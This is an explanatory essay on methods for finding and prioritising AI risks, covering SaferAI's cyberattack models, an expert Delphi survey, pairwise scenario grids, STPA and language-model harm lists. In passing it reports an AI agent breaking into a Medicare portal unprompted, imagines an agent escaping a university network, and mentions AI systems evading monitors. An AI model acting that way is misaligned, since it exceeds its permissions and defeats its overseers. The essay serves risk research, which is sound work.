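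The best argument for the proposal is that it separates the people who write scenarios from the underwriters who estimate the scenarios' frequency. Someone who has spent weeks writing a scenario may become attached to it, while an underwriter who had no part in it can say that its frequency is close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the underwriters are sceptical. If they are as anxious as the writers, the process could produce an exaggerated estimate that leads a regulator to ban or delay a useful system.

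Separating the underwriters from the scenario writers does not protect them from the conjunction fallacy. The participants who misjudged Linda had only read her description. Carpenter and colleagues want stories rich in causal detail, which are the most likely to mislead a reader about probability. The underwriters could first estimate how often a scenario would occur from a bare description, then see the full story only when they estimate the losses. Detail is useful at that stage because nobody can estimate the damage from a market crash without knowing the size of the market.

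The main precedent, the US government's terrorism insurance programme, also supports the estimates of loss better than the estimates of frequency. Insurers receive a precise description of an imaginary attack and estimate what they would have to pay. The questions are mainly about losses, according to Carpenter and colleagues. The programme shows that professionals can put a price on an event that has never happened, but not that they can judge how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues have not tested their own proposal, and they say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it.

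The stories could help people prevent harm even if the frequencies turned out to be unreliable. Carpenter and colleagues want them to include at least one point where a different action would have averted the catastrophe. In the trading scenario, this could be the moment when the programmer notices the copies selling together. A rule requiring makers of such agents to report such selling would be worth considering whether the chance of a collapse is 1 in 28 or 1 in 2,250.

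Publishing the stories is risky because criminals could learn from them, and a misaligned AI system might choose a harm that nobody had written about. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of the speculation private, but fewer outsiders could then point out a missing step or an overlooked defence.

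## Which plausible scenarios should be studied first?

Studying a scenario in depth is expensive, so an analyst with a hundred plausible ones has to choose. SaferAI, which researches AI risk management, had experts estimate the numbers in one model of an AI-assisted cyberattack. This cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to its summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. At that rate, modelling one scenario for each of the 216 cells in the illustrative field would cost more than $2 million, and would take 33 years if the experts did them one at a time.

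### From 560 combinations to nine models

SaferAI faced this choice itself. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cross three dimensions of a cyberattack:

- **Actor:** five levels of attacker, from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states).
- **Target:** the sectors on official lists of critical infrastructure, such as energy and health care. The US list has 16.
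- **Vector:** seven types of attack, such as phishing and denial of service (flooding a website with traffic until it fails).

This gives 5 × 16 × 7 = 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues first favour those that are common in historical data and drop unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets. They then look for scenarios in which AI would make a difference, such as by supplying a capability that matters to the attack, letting criminals attack far more often, or making a new kind of attack possible.

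The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), reports the nine resulting risk models. Each combines the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

| Attacker | Target | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Phishing and email fraud |
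| OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Data theft with bought passwords; phishing for access to sell |
| OC3 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Denial of service; ransomware against a small company; ransomware against a large one |
| OC4 | Critical infrastructure | Sabotage of a small facility; sabotage of a large one |
| OC5 | Targets of interest to foreign states | Espionage with malware that keeps changing its form |

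These nine differ from the 560 cells in how they define attacks and targets. The team rewrote the attack types with help from cybersecurity experts, because a label such as "phishing" describes only one step of an attack. It also merged sectors into four groups of targets and split some targets by size.

Five levels of attacker and four groups of targets make 20 pairs, and the nine models cover only five of them. None covers the fourth group, transport and emergency services. Some of the missing pairs are unrealistic, but an OC5 attack on a power grid is plausible. Because of these gaps, if AI helped OC4 attackers more than OC3 attackers, an analyst could not tell whether the difference came from the attacker or the target. The two ransomware models avoid this problem because they differ only in the size of the victim. The team paired them to find out whether AI helps attackers take on larger,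 better-defended companies.

The team kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers noticeably. In the finished models, late-2025 AI systems raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. For the other two, either the team's expectation was wrong or only more capable systems will help attackers.

### Three false numbers

Murray and colleagues also tested whether expert review would catch bad estimates. They gave a cybersecurity expert a ransomware scenario with twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the written reasons for them. The expert objected to all three.

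| Step of the attack | Original estimate | Falsified estimate | Reviewer's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

This result is encouraging but proves little. The test involved one reviewer, who knew that some values might be false. A reviewer who catches only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight. The published log also omits the reviewer's comments on the nine genuine estimates, so readers can't tell how many of those the reviewer also objected to. Someone who objected to six of the twelve estimates at random would include all three false ones one time in eleven.

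More importantly, the test covered only the numbers within a scenario the team had already chosen. A reviewer who can spot a wrong probability for ransomware may still not notice that another attack is missing from the list.

### When history does the choosing

Favouring common attacks is practical because they have a record of past incidents. SaferAI first uses such incidents to estimate the risk without AI, and then estimates how much AI adds. Without past incidents, the first estimate would be mostly guesswork.

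But this filter can remove the overlooked risks that the search is meant to find. The methodology paper includes novelty among its criteria to counter this. The companion paper lists historical prevalence, realism, expected help from AI and the removal of duplicates as selection principles, but not novelty.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this bias could lead them to miss scenarios such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI-driven worm. They think the bias may be justified over the next twelve months, when new kinds of attack will probably make up a fairly small part of the risk. That is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release a model this year, but less so for a government planning ten years ahead.

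A filter for prevalence can also remove attacks that have happened but are rare. None of the nine models is about a worm that destroys data as it spreads, although WannaCry and NotPetya did enormous damage in 2017. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models this case because few published models explain how AI's hacking abilities might cause harm.

GovAI, an AI governance research centre, surveyed a small group of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. It asked them to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the rare software exploits such worms need. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

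These figures are very uncertain because the sample was small and the premise was hypothetical, but they suggest that one omitted type of attack could matter as much as several included ones. Murray and colleagues cite the GovAI study, so they may have been content to leave worms to other researchers. Even so, a reader who assumed the nine models covered all cyber risk would overlook worms.

Companies' threat modelling typically begins with the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This keeps rare disasters on the list but can overlook the small failures that lead to them. SaferAI's summary cites a 1975 nuclear power study, the first to calculate the risk of reactor accidents, which found that seemingly minor events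 contributed more to that risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident four years later developed through such minor events.

### Asking 272 experts about expected harm

Expected harm accounts for both likelihood and severity. The largest attempt to compare AI risks this way is a survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It covered the 24 kinds of harm in the AI Risk Repository and involved 272 experts from 37 countries.

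The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

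Experts did this twice. They first assumed that companies and governments would add no new precautions against AI risks, and then that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. These were the five risks with the highest average severity under the first assumption:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
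| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Even with precautions, all 24 had at least a 5 percent chance.

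The order within the top five means almost nothing, since the averages differ by at most 0.05. The ranking also depends on which question is asked. Environmental harm is not among the five, but with precautions its chance of catastrophe is 12 percent, as high as that of weapons and cyberattacks. Precautions lower the chance for competition from about 17 percent to 7. Someone deciding where to act might start with competition, because ordinary measures seem to help so much, but environmental harm might be a better choice for study, because the measures people already have in mind seem to leave so much of the risk in place.

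Saeri and colleagues warn against overinterpreting such drops, because a risk that starts higher has more room to fall. They did not ask which precautions would work or how tractable each risk is, so the survey measures the perceived danger of each risk, not the benefit of working on it.

The probabilities may also be too high. Many participants volunteered, they rated only risks in their own field, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The estimates add up to at least 18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1, so on average the experts expected at least two of the 24 risks to reach the catastrophic level by 2030. This need not mean two separate catastrophes, because one event can count under several risks. For example, a pathogen designed with AI would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

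Any ranking by expected harm also depends on what its scale can measure. The survey's scale did not include harm to AI systems themselves, and experts struggled to rate AI welfare on it. Saeri and colleagues therefore caution that the low score for AI welfare does not mean the issue is unimportant.

The survey's categories are too broad to determine which scenarios an analyst should study first. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, includes both an army's autonomous weapons and a lone criminal with a chatbot. The survey can help an analyst decide which group of cells to examine, but the analyst still has to choose the scenarios.

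### Neglect, new safeguards and the value of finding out

Sometimes a less severe scenario is better to study next, since hundreds of people may already be working on the worst one. GovAI chose to study worms partly because of a gap in published work. But neglect is only a reason to look at a scenario, because people also neglect trivial risks.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five criteria for deciding which AI capabilities to prepare for: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Requiring a risk to be new works against the bias toward history, but requiring it to be measurable can bring the bias back, because slow and diffuse harms are often the hardest to measure. A gradual loss of trust in photographs, for example, would probably be too hard to measure, and if trust could recover, the harm would be neither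 instantaneous nor irremediable. These criteria suit a company that must decide when to add safeguards to a model, but they would be a poor filter for a general search.

An analyst can also prioritize scenarios that need a safeguard of their own. If existing precautions would stop a harm, studying it is unlikely to change what anyone does.

The same reasoning applies to uncertainty. Murray and colleagues argue that risk assessors should run the experiments that could most change the estimated risk. But a better estimate is useful only if it could change a decision.

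Suppose a bank is worried about two kinds of AI-assisted fraud. Each would cost it €20 million, and for each there is a safeguard that costs €1 million a year and would prevent it completely. The bank doesn't know the yearly chance of either fraud, but thinks the two possibilities in each row equally likely:

| Fraud | Possible yearly chance | Expected yearly loss | Value of a study that finds the true chance |
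|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% or 15% | €2.5 million | Nothing |
| B | 1% or 15% | €1.6 million | €0.4 million a year |

The bank should study fraud B, even though fraud A is the greater danger. Without a study, it should buy both safeguards, because each costs less than the expected loss. No result from a study of fraud A would change that decision. A study of fraud B has an even chance of showing that the true figure is 1 percent, in which case the bank could skip the safeguard and accept an expected loss of €0.2 million, saving €0.8 million. The expected saving from studying fraud B is therefore €0.4 million.

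### Twelve scenarios that contain every pair

All these criteria are applied to scenarios one at a time, so the highest-scoring ones may be very similar. An analyst who picked the twelve worst scenarios in the illustrative field might end up with twelve versions of a deliberate global attack. Choosing for coverage avoids this because the analyst considers the set as a whole.

When a program has too many combinations of settings to test each one, software testers choose a small set of tests in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. The same method works for the 216-cell field, where twelve scenarios are enough to include all 89 pairs of values.

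To construct them, number the values of each dimension from 0:

- **Actor (a):** 0 state, 1 AI developer, 2 other organisation, 3 individual
- **Intent (x):** 0 harm intended, 1 harm knowingly risked, 2 harm unforeseen
- **Autonomy:** 0 only answers, 1 acts with approval of each step, 2 acts without approval
- **Scale:** 0 local, 1 national, 2 global

Take each of the 4 × 3 = 12 combinations of actor and intent once, and calculate the next two values:

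autonomy = (x + a) mod 3

scale = (x + 2a) mod 3

"Mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by 3. If another organisation (a = 2) knowingly risks harm (x = 1), autonomy is 3 mod 3 = 0, which means "only answers", and scale is 5 mod 3 = 2, which means "global". Timing is "before release" when (a, x) is (0,0), (0,1), (1,2), (2,0) or (3,2), and "after release" otherwise.

| Actor | Intent | Autonomy | Scale | Timing | A scenario that fits |
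|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Intended | Only answers | Local | Before | City police use an unreleased model to pick out peaceful protesters for arrest |
| State | Knowingly risked | With approval | National | Before | A tax office tries out a system it knows to be unreliable, and clerks approve wrongful fines across the country |
| State | Unforeseen | Without approval | Global | After | A military cyber-defence agent mistakes a worldwide payment network for an attacker and disables it |
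| AI developer | Intended | With approval | Global | After | Staff use their company's released agent to plant flaws in a rival's software, which sells worldwide |
| AI developer | Knowingly risked | Without approval | Local | After | A company sells an agent that it knows sometimes deletes files, and it wipes a clinic's records |
| AI developer | Unforeseen | Only answers | National | Before | A developer shares an unreleased model's flu forecast, and a country orders too little vaccine |
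| Other organisation | Intended | Without approval | National | Before | A gang steals an unreleased model and sets it to attack a country's hospitals |
| Other organisation | Knowingly risked | Only answers | Global | After | A publisher sells an AI-written medical guide worldwide despite knowing that it contains dangerous errors |
| Other organisation | Unforeseen | With approval | Local | After | Busy doctors approve AI-drafted orders that send patients home too early |
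| Individual | Intended | Only answers | Local | After | A stalker has a chatbot work out a victim's address |
| Individual | Knowingly risked | With approval | National | After | A celebrity posts AI-drafted diet advice that may be harmful, and fans across the country follow it |
| Individual | Unforeseen | Without approval | Global | Before | A student's experimental agent escapes from a university network and spreads |

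No smaller set would work, because there are twelve pairs of actor and intent and each scenario contains only one. The set ensures that an analyst considers every pair of values at least once, including pairs that seem unpromising, such as an individual before release. SaferAI's nine models, by contrast, cover only five of 20 pairs of attacker and target.

The twelve scenarios cover the pairs of values, but they contain only 117 of the field's 261 combinations of three. For example, they omit "individual", "intended" and "global", which describes someone who uses AI to start a pandemic. The table has an individual who intends harm, an individual who causes global harm and a developer that intends global harm, but no scenario combines all three values. Covering every combination of three would take at least 36 scenarios, because actor, intent and autonomy alone combine in 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 ways.

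The numbering is arbitrary, so an analyst can change which triples appear by renumbering the values. Swapping the numbers for "local" and "global" would change the stalker's row to an individual who intends global harm, and the set would still contain every pair. The simplest solution, though, is to add the most feared triples by hand.

Software testers can rely on testing pairs of settings because many faults appear when just two interact. Nobody has shown that the same is true of AI risks, and the pandemic case suggests that some of the worst need three or more values to coincide.

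The formula also doesn't account for plausibility. Three rows, about the gang, the publisher and the student, contain pairs that a stricter analyst might have removed. If nobody can think of a plausible scenario for a row, the analyst should try other cells that contain the same pairs before ruling out any of those pairs.

### Two ways to choose badly

An analyst can waste money and experts' time on a fanciful scenario, or drop a real risk because it has no precedent. The second mistake can do far more harm. Suppose a risk, if real, would cause $1 billion in harm, and a $10,000 study would have a 1 percent chance of preventing it. The study would have an expected value of $10 million if the risk is real, so it would pay for itself even if the risk had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real.

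Without a limit, this argument would justify studying extremely unlikely scenarios. If the harm were a trillion dollars, the same calculation would support a study at odds of one in a million, and anyone can inflate an estimate of harm. Experts who spend eight weeks on a far-fetched scenario also can't spend that time on ransomware. It is safer to reserve a fixed share of the budget for scenarios without precedent, perhaps three places out of twelve, and rank those scenarios only against one another.

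An analyst could start by spending a day or two writing a paragraph on each of the twelve scenarios, then look for a plausible causal path in each, and build a full model only where the result could change a decision.

Scenarios that aren't prioritised should still be recorded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of companies' safety policies, recommends that developers also publish the risk models they considered but did not prioritise. Outsiders could then challenge the choice, and developers could return to a scenario when circumstances change.

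A reason for leaving a scenario out can stop being true within months. In December 2025, SaferAI's scale of attackers had no level for an AI agent acting on its own initiative, and Murray and colleagues mentioned such an attacker only as a novelty that their selection might miss. Six months later, an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal without anyone telling it to. They may still be right that new kinds of attack were a small part of that year's risk in dollars. But if they had recorded "no known case of an AI agent breaking in unprompted" as a reason for leaving the scenario out, they would have known to reconsider it after the Medicare breach.

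## Does crossing dimensions find risks that other methods miss?

A clear success for crossing dimensions would be a risk that someone identified from a cell before it was known by other means, and that later turned out to be real. Neither of the two closest examples meets this standard.

The Norwegian field of 2006 covered the kinds of attack that later took place on Georgia and in Norway. But it did not discover these threats, because people already knew that states invade their neighbours and that individuals commit terrorism. Koessler and Schuett's scenario of a collapsing food supply is less familiar, but it has not happened.

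There may be other successes that we don't know about, because people rarely record how they first thought of a risk, and if a warning leads someone to prevent the harm, there is no disaster to confirm it. Finding a matching cell after an event proves little, because a grid that covers every possibility has a cell for any event. A correct prediction could also be luck, since an analyst who writes 216 scenarios will probably get a few right with or without a grid. To show that the grid helps, its scenarios have to do better than an equally long list produced some other way.

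### Experiments with design students

The closest experimental evidence comes from engineering, where designers use a version of Zwicky's box called a morphological chart. Its dimensions are the functions a product must perform, and its values are the possible ways to perform each function. A designer forms a concept by combining one value from each dimension.

The results are mixed. In one study, 244 engineering undergraduates proposed solutions for an unreliable fastener, and only 44 chose a systematic technique. Those who used a morphological chart produced slightly fewer ideas than average, with limited variety, while those who used a classification technique produced more ideas and more variety. The students picked their own techniques, though, so the two groups may have differed in ability or effort.

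In another study, design students worked on an elevator for 1,000 floors, learned the chart method partway through, and then continued. The researchers measured the novelty, quality, quantity and variety of the ideas and concluded that the method helped. But by the time the students used it, they had also had longer to think about the problem, which could explain some of the improvement.

Weak evidence supports starting with only a few dimensions. *Concept Exploration Through Morphological Charts* reports two experiments in which participants used charts of different sizes. Charts with fewer functions tended to lead to better concepts, but the largest chart did no worse than the smaller ones.

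These studies were not about risk. A designer is looking for one good product and can ignore the other combinations, but a risk analyst needs variety and novelty. According to *Design Divergence Using the Morphological Chart*, the engineering literature doesn't present novelty as a particular aim of the chart, although the chart's use in design education suggests it can widen the range of solutions students consider.

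A better test would be to randomly assign AI risk analysts to work for a day with or without a grid. Judges who did not know which group wrote which list would merge the duplicates and count the plausible risks that only one group found. They could also check five years later which list contained more risks that had come true.

### Expert votes and incident records

Most organisations instead ask experts or look at past incidents, and these two methods can give very different answers. Lambros and Wilson, in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), compared two rankings of the same 20 security risks for software built on large language models, one by about 29 security practitioners and the other based on 6,639 recorded incidents. Agreement between the rankings was 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, and the uncertainty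 range included zero.

These were the largest disagreements:

| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (instructions slipped into a model's input to hijack it) | 1 | 12 |
| Memory poisoning (planting false information in what an AI system remembers) | 4 | 16 |
| Attacks through a model's connections to other software | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 | 8 |

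Lambros and Wilson think the experts are right about memory poisoning and attacks through connections, and that these threats are too new to have produced many public reports. That is plausible, but the incident counts would also be low if the experts were exaggerating. The disagreement about misinformation is partly a matter of definition, because many of the incidents involve deepfakes, which experts may not regard as a weakness in a language model.

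Both rankings also depend on the list they started from. 2,394 incidents, more than a third of the total, matched none of its 20 entries. These include biased hiring tools and mistaken facial recognition, which are familiar harms but not weaknesses of language models. A grid of actor, intent and timing would cover them.

A grid of general features is unlikely to give anyone the idea of poisoning an AI system's memory. The attack fits the cell for deliberate harm by an individual after the system's release, but so do thousands of others, and only someone who knows how these systems store information would think of it. A grid can still prompt experts to consider a combination they had neglected.

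### Starting from who controls what

Safety engineers in industries such as aviation use a method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from a particular system instead of general features. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, maps who controls what, and asks how each command could become unsafe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, gives the four standard possibilities. Here they are for a command to stop an AI agent that writes a company's software:

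| How the command becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Staff overlook a warning, and a dangerous run continues |
| Giving it causes a danger | The agent stops halfway through an update and leaves the company's security software broken |
| It comes at the wrong time | The agent has already done the damage |
| It lasts for the wrong time | Staff pause the agent but let it resume before they find the fault |

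STPA therefore also crosses dimensions, and ten commands would give 10 × 4 = 40 cells. But one of its dimensions comes from a model of the actual organisation, so the cells are much more specific.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a generic AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. One danger they examined was stopping the agent too late, which can happen even if every part of the system works. Staff may recognise the problem but have to wait for approval, or the warning may sit in a queue. The 216-cell field has a cell for unforeseen harm by an AI developer before release, but an analyst reading it would have to think of the queue on their own.

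Carlucci and colleagues also checked published safety policies for missing responsibilities and found that the policies name someone who can expand a company's internal use of an AI system, but no one who can reduce it. Someone may hold that role without appearing in public documents. Still, an analyst who crossed only actor, intent and timing would have had no reason to look for such a role.

The best evidence for STPA's practical value comes from outside AI. In a Google pilot study that Mylius cites, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found reliability defects in a service. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google made that judgement in hindsight, but the study is closer to a demonstrated success than the Norwegian or food supply examples.

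STPA doesn't produce a complete list either. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards, and they treat their own results as candidates. Mylius argues that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss, but doesn't claim that other systematic methods would miss them.

A model of a system can also leave out something important. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software for running hazard analyses with a language model. Asking the four questions about this software revealed dangers that earlier analyses had missed because they did not treat the analysis tool as part of the system. For example, a report could be emailed before anyone had resolved its errors.

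STPA is least developed for cases where nobody is in control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to describe how people can lose control of AI systems, but it does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents or no single controller. The flash crash of 2010 involved both. Adding the number of agents to a grid as a dimension is easier, but the analyst still has to work out how the agents would interact.

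### Asking language models

Asking a language model to list possible harms is quick and cheap, but different models may give much the same answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The middle 90 percent of the models' answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for AI researchers who had answered the same question. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did.

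Kauk also asked the models to choose the most likely cause from four options: malicious use, competition, failures within organisations, and loss of control over AI. They chose loss of control in 88 percent of answers and competition in 10 percent. At those rates, two answers picked at random would name the same cause about 78 percent of the time:

0.88² + 0.10² + 0.01² ≈ 0.78

This was a forced choice about one extreme outcome, so lists of everyday harms might vary more. But the result suggests that asking ten models is not like asking ten independent experts. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, including published surveys of experts.

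Crossing dimensions could help by making a model consider combinations it would otherwise skip. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that works this way. Given a planned use of AI, the tool pairs common problematic AI behaviours with the people they might affect, and a language model writes examples of harm. For a chatbot that sorts hospital patients by urgency, pairing the behaviour "misses an urgent case" with "patients" would suggest a harm to the patient, while pairing it with "nurses" might suggest that a hospital blames a nurse for the chatbot's mistake.

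Nine responsible AI professionals tried the tool and said in interviews that they found harms and affected groups they believed they would otherwise have missed. This evidence is more relevant than the experiments with design students because it concerns harms from AI. But it relies on the participants' own judgment of what they would have missed, which nobody can check without a list they made before using the tool. The participants also warned that the tool could replace the work of thinking up harms with the demanding work of reviewing them. For example, ten behaviours and twenty affected groups would give 200 combinations to read.

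*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that combines a language model with incident records. The tool describes AI products and 2,034 past incidents on the same eight dimensions, such as the type of technology and the intended users, and shows developers the incidents most relevant to a new product. Each dimension has between 16 and 32 values, so crossing all eight would give about 59 billion cells. Even so, the dimensions left out things that users considered important. Comments from 21 people who tried the tool led Tang and colleagues to add 13 more dimensions, including vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and legal jurisdiction.

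The extra dimensions may have improved the recommendations. The original version beat a simple baseline in 86 percent of comparisons, and the expanded one did so in 91 percent. But Tang and colleagues also changed the criteria for judging the recommendations, and the judge was a language model, so the increase is weak evidence that the extra dimensions helped.

### Three neglected risks

We can test the search for empty cells on risks that most lists overlook. Slattery and colleagues found multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, in only 7 percent of the frameworks they reviewed, and AI welfare in 3 percent (two documents). Gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as society comes to depend on AI, is another useful test case.

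The table shows where an example of each risk would fall on the Repository's grid of entity, intent and timing:

| Example | Cell | Share of all coded risks in that cell | Missing dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading programs react to one another and crash a market | AI, unintentional, after deployment | 14% | How many agents take part |
| People deliberately mistreat AI systems that can suffer | Human, intentional, after deployment | 18% | Who is harmed |
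| Institutions hand over one decision after another to AI until people have little say | Human, unintentional, after deployment | 4% | Whether the harm is sudden or gradual |

None of these cells is empty, so someone who looked only at empty cells would have missed all three risks. The cells for the market crash and the mistreatment of AI systems are the two fullest of the eight. The cell for gradual disempowerment holds far fewer risks than expected, so an analyst who investigated that shortfall might have come closer to finding that risk.

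Adding the three missing dimensions, with two values each, would increase the grid from 8 cells to 64. Crossing them can suggest further scenarios. For example, a gradual harm to AI systems that involves many agents might begin when one company trains its chatbot to deny any distress because customers find complaints upsetting. Its competitors do the same, until nobody can tell from the chatbots' answers whether they suffer.

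This test benefits from hindsight, since anyone can invent a dimension to fit a risk they already know. Some analysts could have included the number of agents in advance, because Turchin and Denkenberger's 2018 grid had a value for many agents. But none of the four published grids compared earlier has a dimension for who is harmed, so none would have prompted an analyst to consider AI welfare.

Three hand-picked risks also aren't enough to show that most gaps are missing dimensions. SaferAI's scale of attackers instead lacked a value for an AI agent acting on its own initiative, and the Norwegian planners had all the values they needed to describe a full invasion but excluded it. These gaps are easier to find than a missing dimension, because a reader can check a list of attackers for omissions and see which combinations are crossed out in the matrix. Nothing in the matrix shows that a dimension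 is missing, even though its absence affects every cell.

One way to find a missing dimension is to compare two risks that share a cell but need different precautions. For example, a self-driving car accident and the flash crash differ in the number of agents involved. Another way is to have people apply the grid to real cases and write down whatever it cannot record, much as the users of RiskLens did.

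### Does a full grid mean a full list?

A grid can miss risks if its dimensions are incomplete, even though it may seem to cover everything because it contains every combination of its values. Daalhuizen (2018), in *Morphological Chart*, gives designers a similar warning that analysing a product's functions does not guarantee finding all the relevant ones. Wisakanto and colleagues use the term "unknown knowns" for risks that stay hidden because of blind spots in the assessment method, and note that these often come to light only once a system is in use.

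A defender of the method could reply that a grid is complete only for its own dimensions, and that it misleads nobody if its users say so. They could also use a second method to estimate how many risks are missing. Suppose one team uses a grid and lists 40 risks, while another uses STPA and lists 30, with 20 risks on both lists. The STPA team found half of the grid team's risks. If it also found half of all the risks that exist, the total is:

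40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The teams have found 50 different risks between them, so about 10 remain to be found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

The calculation assumes that the two teams miss risks independently. If neither team considers harm to AI systems, such risks will be absent from both lists and from the estimate. Two similar methods could therefore produce closely matching lists and strengthen a false sense of completeness. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to use several techniques, which is most useful if they have different starting points, such as general features, a control structure and incident records.

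### Beliefs built into the dimensions

People choose dimensions according to what they already believe. An analyst who thinks of AI harm as the work of bad people and faulty machines will naturally choose actor and intent as dimensions, and the grid will produce variations on that idea.

Other methods have biases too. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that expert votes can favour risks that practitioners have recently read about or that appeared on last year's list. A grid's dimensions are at least explicit, so other people can criticise them. Carlucci and colleagues similarly say that STPA and related methods are meant to let others check an analyst's judgements, not to replace them.

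This is only a partial answer, because a critic still has to imagine the dimensions that are missing. It would help if two groups with different backgrounds, such as security engineers and labour lawyers, chose their dimensions before seeing each other's. Using two language models instead would probably help less, if their ideas about dimensions are as similar as their answers to Kauk.

### Harms that build up over time

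A cell describes a fixed combination of features, but some harms come from slow changes. To study these, Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which analysts map how people's tasks depend on one another and examine what happens when each task varies within normal limits.

They found that the same pressures could weaken all of a company's safeguards together, through steps that each seem reasonable. Staff grant more exceptions to the rules and remove alarms that have never caught anything, while the same number of reviewers have to check more and more code.

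An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose four safeguards each independently catch 90 percent of dangerous changes to the company's software. Together they let through 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. If each drops to 70 percent, they let through 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, or 81 in 10,000. They would let through even more if they also started to miss the same changes.

In the 216-cell field, the company could stay in the same cell throughout this decline. An analyst could add a dimension for sudden or gradual harm, or record a sequence of cells, as with an accident that leads to misuse. That would be a useful reminder to look for slow harms, but it would not explain how they develop. Carlucci and colleagues describe a loop in which code written by an AI agent gradually becomes the standard by which reviewers judge the agent's later code. An analyst can diagram this loop,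 but cannot describe it by choosing one value from each dimension.

The objection about time is therefore largely correct. An analyst can use a grid to identify a slow harm that may deserve attention, but needs another method to work out how it would happen. FRAM is one option, but Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that safeguards are weakening in practice. FRAM also assumes that nobody tries to get around the controls, so it would be a poor choice for studying an AI system that deliberately evades its monitors.
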